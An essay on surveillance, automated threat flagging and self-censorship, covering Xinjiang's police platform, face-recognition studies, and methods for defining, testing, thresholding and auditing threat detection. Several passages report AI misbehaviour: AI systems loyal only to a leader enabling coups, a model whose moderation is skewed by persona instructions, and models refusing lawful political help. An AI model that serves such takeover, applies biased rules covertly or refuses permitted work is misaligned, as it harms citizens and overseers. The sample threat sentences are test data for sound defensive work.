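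Much of the software appears to have consisted of simple rules. For example, if someone other than the registered owner was driving a car, the platform prompted an officer to investigate. Rules like this rarely produce factual errors. A man flagged for avoiding his front door had in fact avoided it, and the fault lay in defining a threat so broadly that this counted as one.

The officer then visited the person, asked questions and entered the answers in the app. Officials decided whether to send the person to a "political education" camp. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts approved these detentions, although China's constitution requires one of them to approve every arrest. The organization cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people.

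### From a flag to a camp

*China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (Human Rights Watch, 2020) analyses the "Aksu List", a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people whom officials in one part of Aksu prefecture detained between 2016 and 2018, apparently after the platform flagged them. The reasons officials recorded include studying the Quran without permission, wearing a veil, using a file-sharing app and repeatedly switching off a phone. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it.

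About 10% of the entries list terrorism or extremism as the reason, but none of these includes an accusation that the person committed, plotted or supported violence. Roughly four in five of these entries concern someone whose relative had downloaded or shared banned material or was in detention for terrorism or extremism.

The list contains only detainees, so it doesn't show how many people officials investigated and then left alone. A leaked bulletin gives a partial answer. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four areas of southern Xinjiang over six days in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", criminally detained 706 and put 2,096 under surveillance. About two-thirds of the people flagged were therefore detained, which suggests that human review did very little to filter the software's flags.

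An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that officials at first arrested people who had spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or taken part in riots. After each area received an arrest quota, the official said, they began picking up people who drank, argued with their neighbours or were lazy, and accusing them of extremism. A quota requires officials to find a set number of people, however many real threats there are.

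Human Rights Watch is confident that everyone on the Aksu List is Uyghur, although about a fifth of the people in that area are not. Most of the app's criteria don't mention religion or ethnic group, and the platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, so either the rules or the officials who applied them must have selected people by ethnicity. The case therefore combines an overbroad definition with deliberate targeting.

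By 2019 officials were also using the data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, so a flag could deprive someone of income as well as freedom.

### China's justification, and the platform today

China says it was fighting terrorism, and Xinjiang had seen deadly violence. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, and a bombing at a market there killed dozens in 2014. Some Uyghurs joined armed groups in Syria. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014.

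The Chinese government describes the camps as vocational training centres and called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). The documents are probably genuine. ICIJ, the consortium of journalists that published them, showed them to a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, who found that they fully matched official templates.

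The response was out of proportion even on the government's own figures. In one week of June 2017, officials in four areas sent more people to camps than the government says it arrested as terrorists across Xinjiang in about five years. Chinese officials said in 2019 that the region had not had a terrorist attack for nearly three years. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the government tightly controls news of violence there. And detaining up to a million people would probably prevent some attacks even if the police had chosen them at random.

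The platform still seems to be in use. *Hardwired Repression* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington group that researches security threats, describes it in the present tense and lists signs of ethnic identity among its triggers. C4ADS also found references to American and Taiwanese technology in Xinjiang government documents about data centres from 2024 and 2025. In August 2024 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that China had not repealed many of the laws and policies that caused concern in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch's *China Decade of Impunity for Crimes Against Uyghurs* (2026). But the detailed leaks about flags and detentions date from 2017 to 2019, so it is unclear how many people are now detained because of the platform's flags.

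Evidence from Xinjiang can't show whether the software itself keeps rulers in power, because the government introduced it alongside checkpoints, mass detention and compulsory home visits, which might have suppressed dissent on their own.

### Do Chinese police buy face recognition after protests?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of face recognition across China. They counted 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. They also searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with face-recognition companies.

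They first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much something usually varies. This alone doesn't show that unrest caused the purchases, because an economic downturn, for instance, could lead to both protests and police spending.

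So they used the weather as a natural experiment. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets, but it is hard to see why else it would affect what software the police buy months later. They predicted unrest in each prefecture from 18 weather measurements, combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. A one standard deviation rise in weather-driven unrest raised purchases by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

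This is fairly good evidence that Chinese police buy face recognition in response to unrest. It depends on the assumption that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A flood could violate that assumption by changing a local government's budget, but controlling for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

### Does face recognition reduce unrest?

This is harder to measure. Police buy more face recognition in places with more unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead looked at periods when the weather favoured unrest, and asked whether less of it occurred where the police already had more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

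unrest = *b*₁ × AI + *b*₂ × weather + *b*₃ × (weather × AI) + other factors

"AI" is the number of face-recognition contracts that local security agencies had signed by the previous quarter, and "weather" is the amount of unrest that the weather predicts. The other factors include anything that stays constant within a prefecture over time or affects all of China in a given quarter. If face recognition suppresses unrest, *b*₃ should be negative.

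They found that *b*₂ was 0.92 and *b*₃ was −0.23. In a prefecture with an average amount of face recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. With one standard deviation more face recognition, the same weather raised unrest by only 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less. The reduction was larger where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras without face recognition software had no clear effect.

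The size of the reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from almost nothing to about a half. Face recognition bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference to unrest. This is what one would expect if policing were responsible for the reduction, but the margins of error for the two estimates overlap. The effect in average weather, *b*₁, was only −0.008, so the technology seems to matter mainly when conditions already favour unrest.

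Unlike the weather, purchases of face recognition were under police control, and a force that buys it may also recruit more informers or put more pressure on organisers. The researchers tested a few alternative explanations, including past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and found little support for them, but they could not measure everything a police force does.

They also relied on news reports from a country that censors its news. Their results were similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes censorship a less likely explanation. Still, police who can identify protesters quickly may also find it easier to keep a protest out of the news.

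Suppressing a local protest is also very different from keeping a government in power. Protesters may only want their unpaid wages, and a government can survive many such protests. Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of the security contracts in Xinjiang, the region the government watches most closely.

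The study's title refers to a cycle in which repression also improves the technology. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies produced about 49% more software, some of it for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. This cycle reaches further than the one in predictive policing, because security contracts that follow unrest in one city can help pay for products that governments elsewhere later buy.

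### How people fall silent without punishment

Protest counts leave out the protests that people were too frightened to hold. In *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025) model that fear mathematically. Forrest also worked on the computer immune systems of the 1990s.

In the model, an authority chooses three numbers. Tolerance, *t*, is how much dissent it permits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Surveillance, *v*, is its chance of noticing even the mildest dissent. Severity, *s*, is how harshly it punishes. Each individual has an amount of dissent she wants to express, *d*, and a boldness, *b*, which measures how much she minds holding back. She chooses how much dissent to actually express, *a*.

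The authority notices her with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*, so stronger dissent is easier to spot. Suppose everyone it catches above the limit gets the same punishment. Someone who wants to exceed the limit will then either stop exactly at it or say everything she wants to, because any small step over it already risks the full punishment. Saying everything gains her *b*(*d* − *t*) and costs her, on average, *s*[*v* + (1 − *v*)*d*]. She therefore speaks out if

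*b*(*d* − *t*) > *s*[*v* + (1 − *v*)*d*]

For example, suppose the authority tolerates dissent up to 0.2 and everyone has a boldness of 2.

| Surveillance | Severity | Who holds back to 0.2 | Who speaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | People who want 0.2 to 0.6 | People who want more than 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | People who want 0.2 to 0.7 | People who want more than 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Everyone who wants more than 0.2 | Nobody |

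In the last row, the authority punishes nobody because nobody exceeds the limit, so it would look lenient to anyone who judged it by its arrests.

The pattern reverses if the punishment grows with the offence. With surveillance of 0.5 and a severity of 2, people who want to express dissent of up to 0.6 now do so, while those who want to express more limit themselves to 0.6. People still voice mild criticism because it is hard to spot and carries a small penalty.

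The model's results hold even if individuals don't know how much surveillance there is and act on their own estimates. This fits the behavior of foreign students in the United States who stopped writing about Gaza after a fairly small number of arrests.

An authority that permitted no dissent, detected all of it and threatened a severe enough punishment could silence everyone without punishing anyone. Real governments rarely have the knowledge or the freedom to start with such a policy. Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that began with a moderate policy, changed one setting slightly at a time, and kept any change that reduced the combined burden of dissent and punishment.

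In one simulation with 100,000 people, the authority first let everyone speak, because punishing so many would have been too burdensome. It then gradually lowered the amount of dissent it tolerated while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. People reduced their dissent a little at a time, and by round 5,000 hardly any remained. But when people were bold enough on average and wanted to express a moderate amount of dissent, the authority almost never reached a policy that suppressed them. The researchers conclude that defiance matters most early on, before others have fallen silent and the remaining dissidents have become easy to punish.

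These results depend on the model's simplifying assumptions. In the model, surveillance uses none of the authority's resources, and the authority never punishes anyone who stays within the limit. Its subjects can't organise or overthrow it, and their boldness stays the same however badly it treats them.

Dropping that last assumption weakens the deterrent. If the authority in the table's last row also punishes three in ten people who appear to obey, the extra risk from speaking out falls by 30%, and people who want to express more than about 0.85 speak out again. In Xinjiang, where people could be sent to a camp because of a sister's phone calls, keeping quiet offered much less protection than it does in the model.

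### How neutral moderation can silence a minority

*Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) models a platform where people go quiet even though nobody in charge wants them to. The platform's users belong to either a larger or a smaller political group. It removes some abusive posts, applies the same standard to everyone, and never removes a civil post by mistake. Removing abuse leaves readers more attention for other posts, so each civil post reaches more people.

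Whether a writer welcomes those extra readers depends on how they react. Suppose a hostile reaction hurts her as much as a friendly one pleases her. With the likelihoods of each reaction that Bao and Liu assume, the average value to her of one more reader is

1/4 − *hq*

where *q* is the share of readers from the other group, and *h*, between 0 and 1, is how much readers care about a writer's group rather than her manners. On a platform split 70 to 30, with *h* at 0.5, a writer from the majority gets 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10 from each extra reader. A writer from the minority gets 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10. Stricter moderation therefore leads the first to post more and the second to post less.

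The result depends on every post being equally likely to reach every reader. Personalised feeds would protect minority writers from hostile readers, but they would also shrink those writers' audience and could revive abuse within each group.

It also depends on the platform leaving hostile reactions alone. With the same 70 to 30 split, minority writers begin to withdraw once *h* passes 0.36. If the platform removed enough hostile replies to halve the harm they do, that threshold would rise to 0.71. A platform that wants to protect minority speech may therefore do more good by moderating replies than by removing more posts.

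The model's numbers are only illustrative, but it is useful for judging companies such as Meta because it shows that a drop in a minority's posts doesn't prove that the rules or the software are biased. The model doesn't include a ruler, but where most users support the government, even-handed moderation could still reduce posts by the government's critics.

### Measured chilling effects

Studies of real behaviour support the idea that people withdraw when they think they are being watched. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, before and after Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance in June 2013. Views had been rising before the leaks, then dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop. Interest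 in terrorism may have been fading for other reasons, and reading an encyclopedia is not dissent, but the study suggests that people avoided even a lawful and private activity.

In *Self-Censorship Under Law*, Mona Wang and Jonathan Mayer (2023) studied a more direct threat, the national security law that China imposed on Hong Kong in June 2020. Hong Kong's Twitter users were over a third more likely than a comparison group to delete or restrict their accounts, and more than twice as likely to delete old posts. They also posted less about subjects that China censors.

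Respondents to a survey Penney published in 2017 expected a personal legal threat or certain government surveillance to silence them more than a law on the books would. Daymude and colleagues point out that this fits their model, in which the chance and severity of punishment matter as well as the rule itself. However, people's answers about imagined situations may not match what they would do.

None of these studies isolates the effect of automated detection. Snowden revealed a whole system of surveillance, and Hong Kong's law came with arrests and the threat of long prison sentences.

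### Ruling with fewer people

Rulers have depended on people who could refuse to obey them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. They are mainly concerned with AI much more capable than face recognition, but surveillance has also depended on many people's cooperation. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff, and even more informers, in a country of 16 million.

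The evidence from China is mixed on whether automated detection reduces the need for staff. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought face recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits were desk staff. But Xinjiang's platform created a great deal of work. The authorities had been sending about 200,000 officials and other state employees to visit people's homes since 2014, and the platform's app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks.

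The official who described the arrest quotas told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues later rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he said yes, record that everything was fine. The official wasn't sure whether they did this out of conscience or tiredness, but it protected people either way. A language model that questioned villagers by phone would not get tired, and a government could test it in advance to make sure it wasn't lenient with anyone.

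One reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that repression can provoke revolt. In July 2024 Bangladesh's government shut down the internet while its security forces killed hundreds of protesters. The protests grew, and the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country on 5 August. China had a much milder case in November 2022, after at least ten people died in a fire in Urumqi and many Chinese blamed Covid restrictions for trapping them. Protests spread from the city, which is in China's most heavily watched region, to Shanghai and Beijing. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks.

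The Communist Party remained in power, and police reportedly used phone data to trace people who had taken part in the protests. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, but it may have stopped them from continuing. This is compatible with the findings suggesting that face recognition makes scattered local unrest less common. The data from Chinese prefectures can't show whether face recognition could save a government that most people had turned against.

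Another reply is that frightened subjects mislead their rulers. The more a ruler represses people, the less he knows about what they really think, a problem the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. The false reports about villagers in the fields went into the same platform that officials used to judge loyalty. Better sensors could show that a man had not been in the fields, but not what he thought of the government. A model trained on his answers would learn what frightened people say to officials.

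A government that knows this may also come to distrust silence. In Xinjiang, officials already had to watch people who had stopped using smartphones or talking to their neighbours.

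## Specifying a threat so that dissent is left out

Police in Xinjiang investigated people for avoiding their own front doors because the police platform's definition of a threat was too broad. A definition is one of the easier parts of a system to fix, particularly now that language models can apply one written in ordinary sentences.

### Acts and intentions

A usable definition of a threat describes what someone does or credibly intends to do. Threatening to shoot a councillor or sending money for the rifle meets that standard, but despising the council or having a cousin in an armed group does not. Many harmless people have such opinions or relatives, so a flag based on either is weak evidence of a threat.

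Violent words can also be harmless, as in the union organiser's text about blowing up a meeting. The definition should therefore specify what counts as evidence of intent, such as a particular target, a date, a weapon or signs of preparation, so that the software can look for it.

A definition of a threat should name the kinds of lawful speech that resemble threats, such as news reports, protest, satire and quotation. For *Beyond the pale* (2026), researchers read 30 texts that a model had picked out as extremist. Ten were extremist, and four were news articles about extremism or terrorism. An instruction to find "extremist content" doesn't tell the software how to treat such articles.

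### Rewriting a vague definition

A vague definition can look precise if it comes with numbers. *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) rates extremist text written by AI from 0 to 4. Level 1 is "ambiguous or suspicious content without clear extremist ideology", and level 2 includes sympathy for extremist views. The scale is graded partly to protect political dissent, and the paper treats everything up to level 2 as arguably free expression. But a police force that borrowed the scale would give a terrorism score to people who merely sounded suspicious.

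If an interior ministry tells its software to flag "support for extremism, hostility to public institutions, links with violent groups, and ambiguous or suspicious content", each of those phrases needs a replacement.

| Vague wording | Whom it could catch | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Support for extremism | A student who calls for an arms embargo, which could count when US officials left "support" for terrorism undefined | Threatening serious violence, urging others to commit it soon, or helping with it |
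| Hostility to public institutions | A newspaper that reports deaths in custody | Nothing. A threat against an official counts in the same way as a threat against anyone else |
| Links with violent groups | A reporter who interviews militants | Supplying money, weapons, recruits or information for an attack |
| Ambiguous or suspicious content | Anyone whose slang the software doesn't know | A separate "unclear" label, which leads only to a person reading the post |

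With evidence of intent and the exclusions added, the ministry's instruction might read:

1. Flag a post if its author threatens serious violence, urges others to commit it in a way likely to succeed soon, or knowingly gives or seeks practical help with it. Serious violence means killing or injuring people, or destroying property in a way that endangers them.
2. Look for evidence that the author means it, such as a particular target, a time, a weapon or preparations.
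3. Ignore the author's beliefs, religion, nationality and friends, and the author's opinion of any institution.
4. Do not flag plans for a non-violent protest, even one that breaks the law. Do not flag reporting, satire, fiction, song lyrics or quotation.
5. Line 4 does not protect an author who also does something in line 1 in earnest.
6. Apply the same standard whoever the author is and whoever the target is.
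7. If the post has two reasonable readings, mark it "unclear" and send it to a person. Delete the mark if that person finds no threat.
8. For every flag, quote the words that justify it and give the part of line 1 that they meet.

A post that says "I'll be waiting outside the director's house tonight with a rifle" meets lines 1 and 2. It is unclear whether "Somebody should pay that judge a visit" does. A sit-in at the ministry may still be trespass, and the police can deal with it as such, but it doesn't make anyone a possible terrorist.

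Line 5 sets a limit because an exclusion without one is easy to abuse. For example, a man who quotes someone else's threat and adds that he will carry it out himself has made a threat.

### How language models apply a written policy

An operator can apply a written policy with a language model by putting the policy and the post into the model's input and asking for a decision. The operator can also include past posts with the correct decisions as precedents.

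In September 2026, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared these methods in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that they had labelled themselves under its policy. A quarter of the posts were chosen at random, and 2.7% of those broke the rules. They scored each system by F1, which is high only if a system finds most violations and is usually right when it flags something. The best model, Gemini 3.5, did about equally well with written rules and with labelled examples.

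| System, on random posts | Violations found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with written rules | 67% | 55% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 with labelled examples | 67% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Bluesky's own system | 12% | 100% | 0.22 |

Fewer than 30 of the random posts broke the rules, so the difference between 0.60 and 0.59 is not meaningful. But labelled examples made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to run and slowed Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, by a factor of about 6.5.

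The wording of the rules made more difference. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models detailed rules with exceptions, instead of only a short description of each label, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. This is good evidence that models use exceptions, but only indirect evidence about dissent, because most of the detailed rules concerned subjects such as nudity and gore.

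Precedents can also mislead. The models did worst when given the past violations most similar to the post they were judging, because they then flagged too many posts. A harmless post about a bombing, for example, would be shown alongside similar posts that broke the rules. But *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that five similar precedents improved one model's decisions, so the result depends on the model and on how the operator chooses the examples.

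Written rules also help protect dissent because a lawyer or journalist can read a rule and object to it, whereas a mistake in a collection of precedents is hard to see. Meta's Arabic classifier learned from reviewers who had misread Palestinian dialect, and nobody could have found that out by reading Meta's policy.

### Layered rules and disputed cases

Real policies have exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, as in lines 4 and 5. In *SafePyramid* (June 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues tested how well models follow such policies. They wrote 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, and three policies for each. The first policy had about 16 independent rules. The second added rules that could cancel or tighten others, for about 29 in total. The third had about 33 rules, written in an invented vocabulary so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. A model passed only if it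 named exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |

This test is much harder than deciding whether to flag one post, and newer models have since replaced both of the models tested. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the totals. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as one the chatbot endorsed when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. The same mistake could get a reporter flagged for quoting a militant. Models also applied exceptions that didn't fit because one phrase looked relevant, and a real threat could pass as satire in the same way.

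GPT-5.5's score on the second kind of policy rose from 35.3% to 51.5% when it was asked about one rule at a time, with the related exceptions beside it. An operator should therefore keep a definition short and put each exception next to the rule it limits. The eight-line definition could be split into a few questions, starting with whether the author is serious.

Some posts are hard to judge however clear the rules are. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, January 2026) analyzed 4.3 million moderation decisions from 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers enforce local rules with the help of simple bots. In 13.5% of the decisions, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. Most of these disputes began with a bot and ended with a human, and in 93% of those the bot had removed a comment that a human then restored. One bot removed a comment containing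 the word "entrenched" because a filter meant for transgender topics matched the letters "tren".

Crude software got those easy cases wrong, and cases that humans disputed were harder. Alipour and colleagues gave six language models each community's rules and asked them to predict the final decision, using equal numbers of approvals and removals. The best model, Llama 70B, had an average F1 score of 0.61 on comments that humans had handled without dispute and 0.51 on disputed ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5. The communities were mostly political and had volunteered to publish their records, so the rate of disagreement may differ elsewhere.

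If experienced moderators disagree, the "correct" answer may only be the opinion of whoever acted last, which no model can reliably predict from the text. This is the reason for line 7. A system that must answer yes or no will turn this disagreement into flags that look confident.

### Test sets built from pairs

Before using a definition, an operator can test it on pairs of nearly identical posts, one a threat and the other harmless.

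| Should raise a flag | Should not |
|---|---|
| "I'll be at the courthouse at nine with a rifle." | "He wrote that he'll be at the courthouse at nine with a rifle. I've called the police." |
| "Surround the police station tonight and bring petrol." | "Surround the police station tonight and bring candles." |
| "I've got the minister's route. Who has explosives?" | "I've got the minister's route. Who has placards?" |

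Software that reacts to the words "rifle" or "police station" will treat both posts in a pair alike. It could still score well on ordinary test data, because most posts that contain neither are harmless.

The method draws heavily on *HateCheck*, a test set for hate speech built by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020). They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 3,728 short cases for 29 tests. Eighteen tests covered kinds of hateful statement, such as "I hate immigrants", and eleven covered harmless statements that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants".

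Two commercial products had opposite faults in the tests. Google's Perspective caught every direct threat but correctly cleared only 15.6% of posts that quoted hateful statements to condemn them. SiftNinja cleared 79.8% of those posts but caught only 4.5% of the threats. An operator who looked at only one of these tests could have chosen either product, depending on the test.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to languages including Arabic and Mandarin, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its results, accuracy on direct threats ranged from 59% to 100% across twelve models, so a model that does well in English needs separate testing in other languages. *SITO* (2026) uses small edits to test whether a commercial safety service misses harmful text or flags harmless text in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.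 It also cautions that test cases written by language models can be easier than those written by people.

### The symmetry test

A symmetry test checks whether the same words would raise a flag if they were aimed at the operator's opponents. Officials can apply it first to the definition of the threat. For example, Trump's memorandum on political violence lists anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity among the motives of violent people. Its drafters could have substituted anti-communism and hostility to Islam, then considered whether they still wanted the FBI to treat those opinions as warning signs. If not, they should have removed the original phrases.

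The next step is to test the software with pairs of posts that differ only in their target. Suppose an operator tests 400 pairs, each with one post attacking the government and one attacking the opposition. In 30 pairs the software flags only the attack on the government, and in 10 only the attack on the opposition. If the target made no difference, either post would be equally likely to be the one flagged in these 40 pairs, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 such tests. The operator should then look for the cause.

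In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four language models by inserting each of seven groups into 421 sentence templates from HateCheck (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026). All four models had over 95% accuracy on the whole HateCheck set, averaged over hateful and harmless cases. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

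Adding a written definition that named sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. The definition left out immigration status, and Hy4 then missed more hatred of immigrants; its outputs cited their absence from the list. Anyone who writes a definition should therefore expect a model to treat whatever the definition leaves out as excluded, and should test whether the model applies the parts that are there.

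A system can also treat the same political activity differently depending on which government is involved. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked language models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or fictional place. They were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. The experiment measured refusals to help rather than threat flags, and it can't show whether Chinese regulation caused the difference. But the same design would work for testing any system that scores posts about protest.

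A definition of a threat must treat all sides alike, but that is not enough to exclude dissent, since software that flagged all criticism of anyone would also meet this requirement. Treating all sides alike does not require equal numbers of flags, because one movement may make more threats than another.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Even with a good definition, the software can only estimate how likely a post is to be a threat, so someone has to choose the threshold. Let *p* be that probability, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the flag does harm only if the post is harmless. Leaving it alone has an average cost of *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

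*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives *p* × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the operator should flag when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If one miss is as bad as 999 false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. At that threshold, the operator accepts 999 false alarms to catch one real threat.

Given a threshold, the formula also shows how bad a miss is assumed to be compared with a wrongful removal. Meta's normal threshold of 80% for hostile comments implies that a miss is a quarter as bad, while the 25% it adopted for the Palestinian territories implies that a miss is three times as bad.

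An institution will set the threshold too low if its false alarms mostly harm other people. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 99 false alarms, so the right threshold is 1%. If an agency feels only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, because the traveller misses her flight and the agency doesn't, it will treat a miss as being as bad as 990 false alarms. Its threshold will be about 0.1%, ten times too low, even if everyone there is honest and careful. Liu and colleagues expect something similar from AI developers who risk punishment for what their models allow but not for what the models refuse. Conversely, a platform that suffers little when its users receive threats may set the threshold too high.

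The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the operator does next, so each action needs its own threshold. Suppose that having a second person read a harmless post does one unit of harm, and that missing a real threat does 999. These figures, like the others here, are invented.

| Action | Cost if the person is harmless | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| A second person reads the post | 1 | 0.1% |
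| The platform hides the post pending review | 111 | 10% |
| Police question the author | 999 | 50% |
| Police detain the author | 8,991 | 90% |

A single threshold for all four would be far too low for detention or far too high for a second reading. But the formula can't be the only protection, because an official who gives enough weight to a missed threat can use it to justify detaining almost anyone. The law therefore has to require evidence for serious measures, whatever result the formula gives.

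The formula also depends on the software's probabilities being right, and they often aren't. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the average gap between how confident models were and how often they were correct. The gap was about 13 percentage points for specialised moderation models on material they had not trained on, and about 20 for general-purpose models. In Wang and Song's test, one model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, gave a confidence of at least 90% for 84% of its mistakes.

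With errors that large, a 0.1% threshold is meaningless unless the operator checks it against results. To do this, the operator can group past posts by score and count the real threats in each group. Finding even ten threats among posts with a true probability of 0.1% would take about 10,000 reviews, which is a good reason not to act on such a low score alone.

### Do narrow definitions help attackers hide?

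A critic of the eight-line definition could say that an attacker will read it, leave the date and the weapon out of a post, and call the rest satire. Some attackers post only grievances before they act, so a definition that excludes opinions will miss them.

There is evidence that software applies narrow definitions poorly. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested models with a definition based on hostile intent that excluded quotation, criticism and reporting. In a sample of 20,000 online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 25% of those that met the definition and GPT-5.2 found 33%. On another set of posts, they found 80% and 90%. The correct answers came from a third model's scores, which matched the majority view of five human reviewers about 84% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result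 suggests that excluding quotation can make a model miss comments it should detect.

A broad definition can cause investigators to miss more attackers, because their time is limited. Suppose that 100 people in a population of ten million are planning attacks. A narrow definition flags 40 of them and 1,000 harmless people. A broad one flags 70 of them and a million harmless people. If the agency can investigate 10,000 people, it can check everyone flagged under the narrow definition and find all 40 attackers among them. Under the broad definition, it could check only about one in a hundred of the people flagged, and if it chose them at random, it would find fewer than one attacker on average. Ranking them well would help, but the best evidence for ranking would be the acts and preparations that the narrow definition already requires.

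The agency can also publish its definition without revealing how it searches. Attackers already know that threatening to kill people attracts attention. The agency can keep secret which slang and forums its analysts watch, because the public doesn't need those details to judge whether the definition covers lawful protest. Tips from relatives and ordinary detective work can still identify someone who never posts a threat. But a narrow definition will sometimes miss a person whom a broader one would have caught, and its supporters should admit that.

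### When the operator ignores the definition

A definition of a threat that leaves out dissent does not restrain an operator who wants to find critics. The mayor's aide who loads photographs of the stadium's opponents never consults it. An operator can also distort a system without changing its published policy. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) told language models to judge posts as people with particular political views. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, was about as accurate as before on a general hate speech test (78.3%, up from 78.0%), but its treatment of political targets changed much more.

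| Target of the post | Flagged when the model played a left-wing person | Flagged when it played a right-wing person |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |

A few sentences in the instructions were enough to do this, and someone who checked only overall accuracy would have missed it. A symmetry test would probably have caught it if the tester had access to the system in use rather than a tidier version prepared for the test.

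Zhang, Peng and Loftin distinguish between whether a model applies a rule correctly and whether anyone should apply that rule. Paired tests check only the first, so a government that openly defines criticism as a threat can pass them.

A written definition makes some abuses easier to prove. The analysts who reported Rümeysa Öztürk over her article in a student newspaper had no definition of support for terrorism, so no one could show that they had broken one. Under line 8, they would have had to quote words in which she threatened, urged or helped with violence, and there were none.

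## Auditing: how to find wrongful flags

A written definition of a threat protects people only if an auditor checks the system's flags against it. She can sometimes estimate how often the flags are wrong from a sample of a few hundred, even if the system makes millions of decisions. But she needs the right records, and she has to be able to report a bad result without losing her job.

### What an auditor needs

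The auditor starts with a random sample of flags, because an operator who picks the examples will pick ones that make the system look good. For each flag, she checks whether it met the definition in force on the day it was raised, then whether the flagged activity was lawful dissent. If 120 of 400 sampled flags fail to meet the definition, and another 60 meet it but flag protest or journalism, the operator can truthfully report a precision of 70% even though 45% of the flags are wrongful.

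The auditor also needs a random sample of what the system did not flag, so she can find threats it missed and cases where it flagged some people's words but not the same words from others. She should also ask for any list of exemptions, because a friend exempted as a favour won't appear among the flags.

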